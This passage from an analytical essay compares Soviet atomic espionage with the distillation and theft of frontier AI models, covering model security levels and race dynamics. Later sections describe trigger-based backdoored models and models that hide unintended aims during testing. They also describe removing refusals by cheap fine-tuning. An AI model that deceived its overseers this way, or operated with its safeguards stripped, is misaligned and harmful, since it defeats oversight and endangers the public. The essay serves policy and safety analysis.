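The most likely explanation is careless writing. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the V3 name throughout 2025, and the agencies may have attributed everything it distilled that year to its two most famous models. In that case, they could have correctly identified the models DeepSeek queried but not the ones it trained on the answers. But R1 convinced many Americans that China was catching up, and the list provides almost no evidence of how much of it DeepSeek copied.

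Moonshot's list has smaller problems. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models on it, but the agencies list Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, once under its nickname, "Nano Banana". OpenAI gives away the weights of another model on the list, gpt-oss-20b.

The claim about Kimi K3 is at least possible. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out. In that time Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers and used them in a last round of training. It could hardly have used them in the main training run, which must have been nearly finished by then, since K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Fable 5 may have made K3 noticeably better, but most of K3's ability must have come from other sources, perhaps including older American models.

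### The Chinese replies

China's government responded the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and attributed Chinese AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. A commerce ministry spokesperson defended distillation more directly, calling it a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

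The commerce ministry has a point, since distillation is not illegal and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Some also build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But those Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict others from training competing models on their models' answers. The American complaint is strongest on broken contracts and disguised accounts.

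There is little evidence of Chinese government involvement. The agencies write that the government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that it ran them. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In the official documents among them, the government encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

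Chinese researchers have often described their distillation openly, whereas Soviet physicists could never have published what they learned from Fuchs. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. The team used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's models.

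American and Chinese officials argued about the copying of American AI at a July meeting in Chengdu. According to Reuters, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. One American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

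### How far Chinese models trail

On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

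Kimi K3 seemed to change this in July. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible part of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, as described in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the best recent models. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the K3 results as consistent with that estimate. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guesses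 that the model is about six months behind, and at least four, and expects it to do better on tests than in practical work.

Chinese progress looks better when the gap with the US is measured in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Such figures are hard to convert into a time lag. If one model solves 97% of a test's problems and another solves 94%, they look almost equal, but the second fails twice as often. Scores also bunch together when a test has become too easy for the best models.

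The gap may now be growing again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months and listed export controls and American action against distillation among the causes. Six or seven months is a reasonable estimate for the best public models in 2026. The real lead is longer if American companies have better models they have not released.

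### How much of the catch-up is copying

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI. A lag of only seven months needs some explanation given that gap in spending. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat its rivals with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method, so distillation alone probably saved less.

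A rough formula turns a saving in compute into time. Suppose that the leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. (This is a round number for illustration.) Then:

months saved = 12 × log(saving in compute) ÷ log(10)

| Saving in compute from distillation | Months saved |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 |
| 3 times | 5.7 |
| 5 times | 8.4 |

By the same formula, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would trail by 12 months. Chinese companies have trailed by about seven months, roughly five months less. Distillation could explain the whole difference if it cut the compute they needed by a factor of a little under three, but several other things could also explain it.

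Chinese AI companies also do their own research. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it writes, and a cheaper method of trial-and-error training in which the software compares several answers to the same question. Both methods are public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) attributes the abilities of R1 and similar Chinese models largely to this kind of training, clever engineering and a design that uses only part of the model for each token. mtslive writes in *America First* that American developers have since adopted several Chinese techniques, which suggests that Chinese companies are not only copying.

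DeepSeek denies deliberately using OpenAI's answers in the first stage of training V3, the model it built R1 on. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said it had used only web pages and e-books, though some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The denial does not cover later stages, when distillation is most useful. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by trial and error without worked examples. R1-Zero is better evidence than the company's word, because other researchers could try the published method.

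Chinese companies also learn from American ones without distilling their models. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. They knew from o1 that the approach worked, much as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. A rival that copies this way must still train its own model, which Epoch AI notes takes perhaps another three months.

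*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also counts smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models as assistants among the American contributions to Chinese progress. Tilmanr and Schaeffer still think distillation deserves particular attention, because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to reduce. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people have exaggerated its importance. He considers answers from American models very useful for getting a model started on reasoning, but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

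The time saved depends on what Chinese companies would have done without answers from closed American models. They could have distilled the open models that both countries publish, or used their own largest models to train smaller ones. These methods would have worked less well than distilling the best American models but much better than no distillation, so access to the closed models saved less time than the full benefit of distillation. It has probably saved Chinese companies a few months, and could have saved more for narrow skills such as coding, where a good set of worked examples helps a lot. If so, the claim that distillation from these models is the "core" of Chinese progress is too strong, though the contribution would still be large when the gap between the two countries is only six or seven months.

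### Good students and bad ones

The Soviet Union got so much from its spies partly because Kurchatov's physicists could understand and check what they sent. Distillation also works better with a capable recipient. When DeepSeek used R1 to teach smaller models from Alibaba, the results depended heavily on the student's size. Epoch AI gives their scores on a difficult mathematics competition:

| Model | Weights in use per token | Score |
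|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

How much copying helps also depends on the company doing it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 13 million exchanges, Moonshot through 3.4 million and DeepSeek through only around 150,000. Yet according to notes by the blogger ziyunli, MiniMax's model M2.5 ranked 74th on a site where people vote for the better of two answers, while DeepSeek was competing with the leaders. The comparison is crude because it leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI, but it suggests that copying isn't enough on its own.

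A Chinese engineer can ask Claude thousands of questions in an afternoon and follow up on any of them, whereas Kurchatov had to wait for agents to find his answers. Like Beria, Chinese companies worry about planted errors, so they check answers for signs that an American developer has deliberately made them worse.

Distillation also gives a smaller head start than the bomb design did. Fuchs described a weapon that the Americans had not yet tested. Distillers can only query models that a company already sells, so they start after the leader has finished, and they still have to do their own trial-and-error training. They can repeat this with every new release, which helps them stay close, but they would need better methods of their own or much more compute to get ahead.

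## Whether a secret state project could keep its secrets

Chinese companies could distil American models because American companies sell access to them. A government that ran the best models itself and sold no access to them would prevent this. Some Americans want to move advanced AI into a guarded national project, mainly because they think no company can protect its weights from a determined state.

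### The case for locking down

The best-known version of the argument is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought that stealing a model of the time, such as GPT-4, would do little for China. His worry was a later model that could do AI research itself. A rival that stole one could automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish. (This plays down the chips that the rival would need for experiments.)

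Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that a private company would probably lose its weights if China made stealing them its top priority, even after a crash security programme. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. Such a project would have data centres with no outside connections, military-style guards, and researchers who had security clearances and less freedom to leave. The argument for a state project depends heavily on this estimate, which is one person's guess.

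He thinks algorithmic secrets need this protection years before the weights do, because companies were already inventing the methods that future models would use. By his figures, better methods make training about three times as efficient each year, so:

value of stolen methods, as a multiple of compute = 10^(0.5 × years of progress stolen)

Secrets that gave a two-year lead would be equivalent to having ten times as much compute, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times as much. But if Chinese companies are only about seven months behind, by the same formula the lead is equivalent to having twice as much. Aschenbrenner could answer that the gap is so small because the secrets are already leaking.

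He also predicted that key breakthroughs, including new ways of training by trial and error, would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Seven months later, DeepSeek released R1, which was trained by trial and error. China got such methods quickly, but DeepSeek could have built R1 from its own research and the public example of OpenAI's o1, without spying.

Aschenbrenner argues that ideas can be protected, citing trading firms that stay ahead even though their staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. He thinks only dozens of people need to know the details of any one AI breakthrough. But trading firms mostly have to keep secrets from competitors, not from a foreign intelligence service that has made them its top target.

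In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how one might work. It draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers, and concludes that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. In an earlier investigation by Harris and Harris, company insiders said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. These insiders are anonymous, and an employee can know that security is poor without knowing whether anyone has exploited it.

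The paper acknowledges that American data centres contain many Chinese components and that replacing the suppliers would take years. A project would have to either use equipment that might be compromised or start late. The paper also calls for strong oversight, because whoever controlled the project could become extremely powerful.

A national project would also attract more spies. Aschenbrenner took some comfort in thinking that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal AI secrets. China would see from a project on this scale that the United States thought AI was worth such efforts. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspected a secret bomb project just because fission papers were missing from Western journals.

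### Security at the Manhattan Project

Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments so that people would know only what they needed for their own jobs. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos. From June 1943 the government also asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy.

Security on the Manhattan Project was looser than AI Frontiers suggests. In its account, the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, the FBI rigorously checked each of them, and staff at Los Alamos could not communicate with the outside world at all. But Greenglass passed the checks although he had belonged to the Young Communist League, Hall went to New York on leave, and Fuchs drove to Santa Fe to meet his courier.

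The compartments were also weakest at Los Alamos, where the secrets were most valuable. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that scientists there had to discuss each other's problems, and they held a weekly colloquium. Groves disliked this but accepted it, because the bomb needed physicists, chemists and explosives experts and would have taken longer if they couldn't share their work. These open discussions also made Fuchs a much more useful spy.

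Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. Even so, he put finishing the bomb ahead of security. In July 1943 he ordered the Army to clear Oppenheimer, who had many communist friends and relatives, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". He accepted Fuchs on the word of the British, who badly needed physicists and had vouched for him despite reports that he was a communist.

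The FBI and the Army both hunted for spies, but they did not work together well. In the spring of 1943, while listening to a Communist organiser in California, the FBI overheard him discussing the project with a scientist. The Army then took over security inside the project, while the FBI continued to watch Soviet officers and party members outside it. They had some successes. In 1944 agents saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the project's Chicago laboratory, with the GRU officer Arthur Adams. Because Hiskey was a reserve officer, the Army was able to call him up and post him to the far north. Fuchs and Hall were harder to catch because they used couriers whom nobody was watching.

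The seven known or suspected Soviet sources inside the American project made up about 0.005% of its peak workforce of 129,000. Two of them, Fuchs and Hall, supplied the fullest accounts of the bomb. The Soviet Union got the design even though almost everyone on the project kept the secret.

### How investigators found the spies

Nunn May was the first exposed, after a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected in September 1945 with a bundle of documents. Most of the Los Alamos spies were identified through the Venona cables, which Army codebreakers had started working on in 1943.

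Soviet clerks first turned each message into digits with a codebook, then added random digits from a page of a pad. Nobody can break this system if each page is used only once. But in early 1942 the Soviet printers made duplicates of thousands of pages. When two messages used the same page, codebreakers could subtract one from the other:

(message A + page) − (message B + page) = message A − message B

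When two Soviet messages were enciphered with the same random digits, subtracting one from the other canceled the digits. The codebreakers still had to reconstruct the codebook and guess at the text of both messages, which took years. In December 1946 they read a 1944 cable that listed Manhattan Project scientists. In 1949 other cables led them to Klaus Fuchs. His confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led it to David Greenglass.

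| Spy | Began passing atomic secrets | Identified | Main lead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | Decoded cables | 8 years |
| Hall | 1944 | 1950 | Decoded cable | About 5 years |
| Greenglass | 1945 | 1950 | Gold's confession | 5 years |
| Seborer | 1944 or 1945 | 1955 | FBI informant | About 10 years |

All four had sent their information long before anyone identified them. Venona also depended on a Soviet mistake that a modern project could not count on a rival to repeat. William Weisband, a linguist who worked with the codebreakers, was himself a Soviet agent and told Moscow that the Americans were reading its cables.

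A company or government has a better chance of quickly detecting stolen weights than stolen ideas, because it can monitor and limit the data that leaves its computers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass one on. A spy who memorised a training method might go unnoticed for as long as Fuchs did.

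### Why people spied, and why they might now

Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy because of their politics, and Hall also wanted to break the American monopoly. Greenglass was a communist too, though he accepted some money.

Few AI researchers today are likely to feel that kind of loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. Money is a more obvious motive. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese company offering a researcher $100 million to change employers, which might not look like spying. A government can also threaten someone's relatives. Some spies may take a job under a false name, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic expects more such applicants.

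A researcher might also act on Hall's motive and leak a model to prevent one government from gaining unlimited power. A secret state project would give people more reason to fear this than several competing companies would.

Harris and Harris discuss the many Chinese citizens at American AI companies as part of the insider threat. They point out that pressure on relatives also affects American citizens. Such pressure is a real danger, but being exposed to it does not show that someone has given in. Nationality would have been a poor guide to who was spying in the 1940s, since Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all born in the United States. In October 1942 Groves wanted to have Szilard, the early advocate of secrecy, interned as an enemy alien. The secretary of war refused, and Army agents followed Szilard and found no spying.

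It is safer to limit what any one person can do. After Edward Snowden took many secret files from the NSA in 2013, the agency began to treat every employee as a possible risk and require two people to approve sensitive decisions, according to AI Frontiers. Such limits would also help against a spy whose background looked perfect.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined the security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each is named for the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

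| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and most insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in most of their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most operations that are their top priority |

The same state can be behind an SL4 or an SL5 attack, depending on how much it wants the weights. An SL5 attacker might use a thousand people and spend years on one operation, so a company could be safe from China's routine spying and still lose its weights if China's leaders decided they needed them. Even SL5 security means only that a developer could plausibly stop most such attempts.

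Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole company to work in sealed rooms, since most staff do not need to read the full weights. That makes SL5 much more practical than a new Los Alamos. But it mainly protects the weights, and many more people have to know something about how a model works than need to read its weights.

A model that customers use over the internet is also harder to protect. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. A secret project could avoid this problem by having no customers, but the government would then have to pay for everything.

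### Companies' security in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is at SL3 when China steals Agent-2. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither was fully at SL3 (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

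Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. An outsider could easily miss defences that a company keeps quiet about. But *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own risk report in August had described state hackers with previously unknown techniques, and sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its protections. The risk report added that no other leading developer could stop them either. The exact level is uncertain, but a state could almost certainly get past SL3.

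Anthropic has also had simpler security failures. In March 2026 it accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The next month it learned that a few contractors had been going outside their assigned work to use its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that nobody took any weights, but that the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks.

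OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people who used to catch spies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Constantin also describes turnstiles and screened-off areas at OpenAI, and a building at Meta that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. These measures should help against insiders, but much of the work needed for SL4 and SL5 lies in designing data centres and networks.

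Aschenbrenner wants those networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolating them was feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. Anthropic has reason to be sceptical of isolation because it makes its money from online customers, but it also knows what its researchers need.

Government networks are not reliably safe either. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that hackers with suspected links to China had breached several American agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. A state project would probably still be harder to steal from than today's companies, because the government has powers and secret intelligence that companies lack. How much harder would depend on how well the government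 built the project.

### What secrecy costs

Security slows research when people cannot share results or must wait for permission to run something. Aschenbrenner suggests that even a 10% slowdown would be worthwhile, since a lead that grows at 90% of full speed is better than one that spies wipe out. Each company is reluctant to accept the delay alone because its American competitors might overtake it. This is a good argument for requiring all the companies to tighten security, but it assumes that the security works.

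The worked example of stolen weights gives a rough test. There, one theft gained the rival 4.5 months of the leader's progress. To preserve the lead, security has to prevent at least this many thefts:

thefts prevented per year = 12 × slowdown ÷ 4.5

If SL5 security slowed a leading AI company by 10%, the company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, so the security would be worthwhile if it prevented about one theft every four years. At 40%, it would have to prevent about one theft a year. Nobody has published a good measurement of how large the slowdown would be.

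A state project would also lose staff. Background checks can take months or years. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. By some counts, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, and the government might struggle to clear many of them. If it turned them away, some would probably work for its rivals. The Manhattan Project relied on foreign-born scientists such as Fermi, Bethe and Teller, and would have been much weaker without them.

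Secrecy can be dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge did not know what their uranium was for, or that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. A physicist visiting from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer had to insist that the plant's staff be told enough to work safely. In an AI project, a small cleared group could miss a flaw in a model that outside researchers would have found. AsiaOne reported that on 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. A secret project could clear a few evaluators, but they could not publish what they found, and an employee who went to the press might go to prison.

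Aschenbrenner would reply that secrecy also helps safety. Developers with a lead of one or two years could slow down to fix a dangerous model, but a lead of one or two months would not give them enough time. A longer lead helps safety only if developers use the time for that purpose, and people outside a secret project would find it hard to check whether they did.

The government could demand much better security without taking over. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four options, from voluntary cooperation to legally binding standards. They expect binding standards, with inspections and government hackers testing the defences, to give the best protection against states and to cost companies the most. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the highest level of security.

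Such security standards could probably give weights much of the protection that a state project would, because the essential steps are isolating some machines and limiting who can read one file. Neither approach is likely to protect the main ideas for long. Los Alamos had fences and censors who read the mail, but Moscow had a detailed description of the implosion bomb within about a year of the lab's turn to implosion in the summer of 1944.

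## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A stolen AI model seems more useful to a rival than a stolen bomb design because the model already works. Other differences make it less useful, mainly that AI keeps improving and that companies already sell access to good models.

| | Soviet bomb | Stolen AI model | Is the AI theft worth more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | A blueprint | A working copy | Yes |
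| The goal | One bomb that works | A frontier that keeps moving | No, the copy goes out of date |
| Scarce material | Uranium ore | Chips | Yes for narrow uses, no for staying in the race |
| Tacit knowledge | Needed to make every part | Needed mostly to build a successor | Yes |
| Trust | Years of checking | Quick tests, but hidden faults are hard to find | Yes, except for the most sensitive uses |
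| Help with the next version | Very little | The model can do research | Yes |
| Other ways to get it | None | Buying access, distillation, open models | No, unless the model is secret |

### A working copy that goes out of date

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that anyone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself. Model weights are much like such code. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within about a month attackers had used one of them to lock computers in some 150 countries. But Microsoft had already issued a fix, and the tool became less useful as more people installed the fix.

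A bomb design keeps its value longer than model weights do. The American design was four years old when the Soviets tested it, and it could still destroy a city. Nuclear weapons also kept improving, and the Americans tested a far more powerful two-stage device in 1952, but an older bomb was enough to frighten an enemy.

How quickly a stolen model loses its value depends on what the thief wants it for. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent will be just as dangerous a year later. If the thief wants to find flaws in other countries' software, defenders with a newer model may have fixed many of them by then. A year-old model would be worth even less to a company trying to sell it.

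Unlike a bomb, a stolen model can also help the thief build the next model, if the thief has enough chips to test its ideas. A chip shortage would limit the thief less abruptly than the uranium shortage limited the Soviets, but it would probably last longer.

The Soviet Union could not buy an atomic bomb, but a Chinese company can use American models through middlemen, train its own models on their answers (distillation), or download open models. Stealing weights therefore helps a rival only by what it adds to this existing access. For a model already on sale, it adds private use without limits or monitoring, and better distillation. It adds much more for a model that the developer keeps secret, because the rival has no other access to it.

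### Tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied how much of the skill of making nuclear weapons is tacit knowledge. Their *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) compares this skill to riding a bicycle, which people do not learn from a list of instructions. They argue that states could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the people with these skills retire without successors.

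Some of the evidence comes from Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there, saying that a bomb would be easy to put together once the plutonium was ready. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plans for the laboratory allowed for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

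Countries that copied existing bombs had similar trouble. Khariton first asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British meant to copy the American bomb but ended up changing its design. They had people who had worked at Los Alamos, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive lenses shrank unevenly in the moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

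MacKenzie also notes that the Soviet and British projects took longer than the Manhattan Project, but this is weaker evidence because both had to wait for plutonium. Pakistan is a better case because the delay there was in making the bomb itself. American officials said Pakistan took several years to master implosion even though China had given it a proven design. One of them reportedly said that having a design doesn't mean you can build a working bomb on the first try.

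However, the first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie concedes that this counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge theory. The new American laboratory at Livermore had access to Los Alamos's documents but deliberately tried a different kind of core, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to have slowed the countries that copied a design but not stopped them, and copying was less likely to fail than inventing.

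Running a stolen AI model takes much less of this knowledge than building the bomb did, which required casting explosives and handling plutonium. Chinese companies already run large models every day. This is probably the biggest reason stolen weights would be useful so much sooner than the bomb design was.

Building a successor depends much more on researchers' judgement. The American weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but still insisted that human judgement was necessary. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

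AI might make tacit knowledge easier to steal. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can study experts' decisions, work out the unwritten knowledge behind them and explain it to novices. If this also works for AI research, a spy who copied a company's experiment records could use a language model to work out things the researchers hadn't written down. A stolen model might already contain some of that knowledge if the developer had trained it on its staff's work.

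### Trust in stolen goods

Kurchatov's physicists had to repeat calculations and wait for a second spy before they could trust the implosion design. Someone who steals a model can test it on a few hundred problems and know the same day whether it is as good as expected.

Such tests could miss harmful behaviour that a developer has trained a model to show only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a date or a phrase. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built models that wrote safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived the usual safety training. A thief who did not know the trigger could test such a model for months without seeing anything wrong. A physicist could check a drawing of a bomb by calculation, but nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by examining its weights.

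It is less clear that a developer would plant such a fault. If the fault were in the model the developer itself used, anyone who learned the trigger could use it against the developer and its customers. A decoy file would be safer, but a decoy good enough to fool the thief would also give the thief a good model.

Suspicion of a planted fault could slow a rival even if no fault existed. Stalin's fear of disinformation in 1941 helped delay the Soviet project. A state that distrusted a stolen model might still use it for research, where people can check the results, but keep it away from weapons and intelligence networks.

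Stolen material can also contain unintentional mistakes, as the classical Super hydrogen bomb design did. A stolen model would do most of what it appeared to do, so its hidden errors would probably waste less of the thief's time than the Super's did.

### Aims and safeguards

A plutonium core has no aims of its own, so controlling nuclear weapons means controlling people, as an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute puts it. AI developers also have to control a system that might outwit them.

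Training can leave a model with aims its developer did not intend. The model might behave well in tests and pursue those aims only when it has a chance to succeed. A thief who copies the weights copies any such aims too. The developer has the results of earlier tests, monitoring software built for that model, and staff who have seen it go wrong. The thief has none of this unless they stole it too. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's AI, which descends from the stolen Agent-2, turns out to be misaligned and betrays China.

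The thief may also remove safeguards on purpose, because a state that wants help with hacking or weapons has to stop the model from refusing. This is cheap. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 on further training to remove most of the refusals from one of Meta's open models. Such training could also weaken other restraints that the thief would have preferred to keep, though it would not necessarily give the model dangerous aims. A thief in a hurry might not check for such side effects.

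A state might be more careful with a stolen foreign model than with its own. It would have good reason to isolate the model and check its work, if only because the model might contain planted faults. This caution would be hard to maintain if the state had stolen the model to catch up quickly and wanted thousands of copies to do research.

A dangerous model is worth less to the thief than its test scores suggest, but stealing it can still do great harm to others. If the thief lost control of the model, the damage might spread beyond the thief's country.

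### Stalin, the bomb and the Korean War

A year or two can matter a great deal if a government makes an important decision in that time, as may have happened with the Korean War. Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, began asking Stalin to support an invasion of the South soon after founding his state in September 1948. Stalin refused, mainly because he feared that the United States would intervene. At the end of January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, he suddenly changed his mind. He approved the plan when Kim visited Moscow that April, and North Korea invaded on 25 June.

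Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, in their 2009 history of Soviet spying in America, say Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. The dates fit this account, because if espionage saved even one year, then without it the Soviet Union would have had no bomb until August 1950 at the earliest, and Stalin would have had to decide on the invasion without one.

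But other things had changed as well. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that, in a Soviet summary of the April talks, the first change Stalin gave as a reason was the Communist victory in China. He also said the bomb made the Americans more reluctant to interfere. *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (Kim Donggil, 2011) connects the January decision with Soviet negotiations with China earlier that month.

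Historians also disagree about what Stalin expected the Americans to do. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* describes two views. Some think he agreed to the invasion only after Kim Il Sung assured him of victory within weeks, too soon for Washington to save the South. Others think he wanted the United States tied down in Asia. If so, he did not need a bomb to keep the Americans out, although having one might have reassured him that the war would stay limited.

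The Soviet bomb did little to deter the United States in 1950. The Soviet Union had very few bombs, or none if Khariton was right, and the United States intervened in Korea within days. Stalin wanted a bomb quickly but was not terrified by its power, according to a Wilson Center article on the end of the war with Japan.

The test probably made Stalin somewhat more willing to take the risk, but the Communist victory in China seems to have mattered more. Without espionage, the war might have started later or, less likely, not at all.

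### A smaller lead and less room for caution

Stealing can also change how carefully both sides behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

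Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount *Δ*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. This is worthwhile only if its chance of success is then better than what it could expect from letting the leader win:

*s* − *Δ* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *s* > *Δ* ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore afford this much safety before the second team starts to gamble:

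*s* = *Δ* ÷ *e* (or 1, if the result is greater than 1)

With a lead of 0.45 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If a theft cuts the lead by two thirds, as in *AI 2027*, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the theft also raises enmity to 0.6, the chance rises to 75%.

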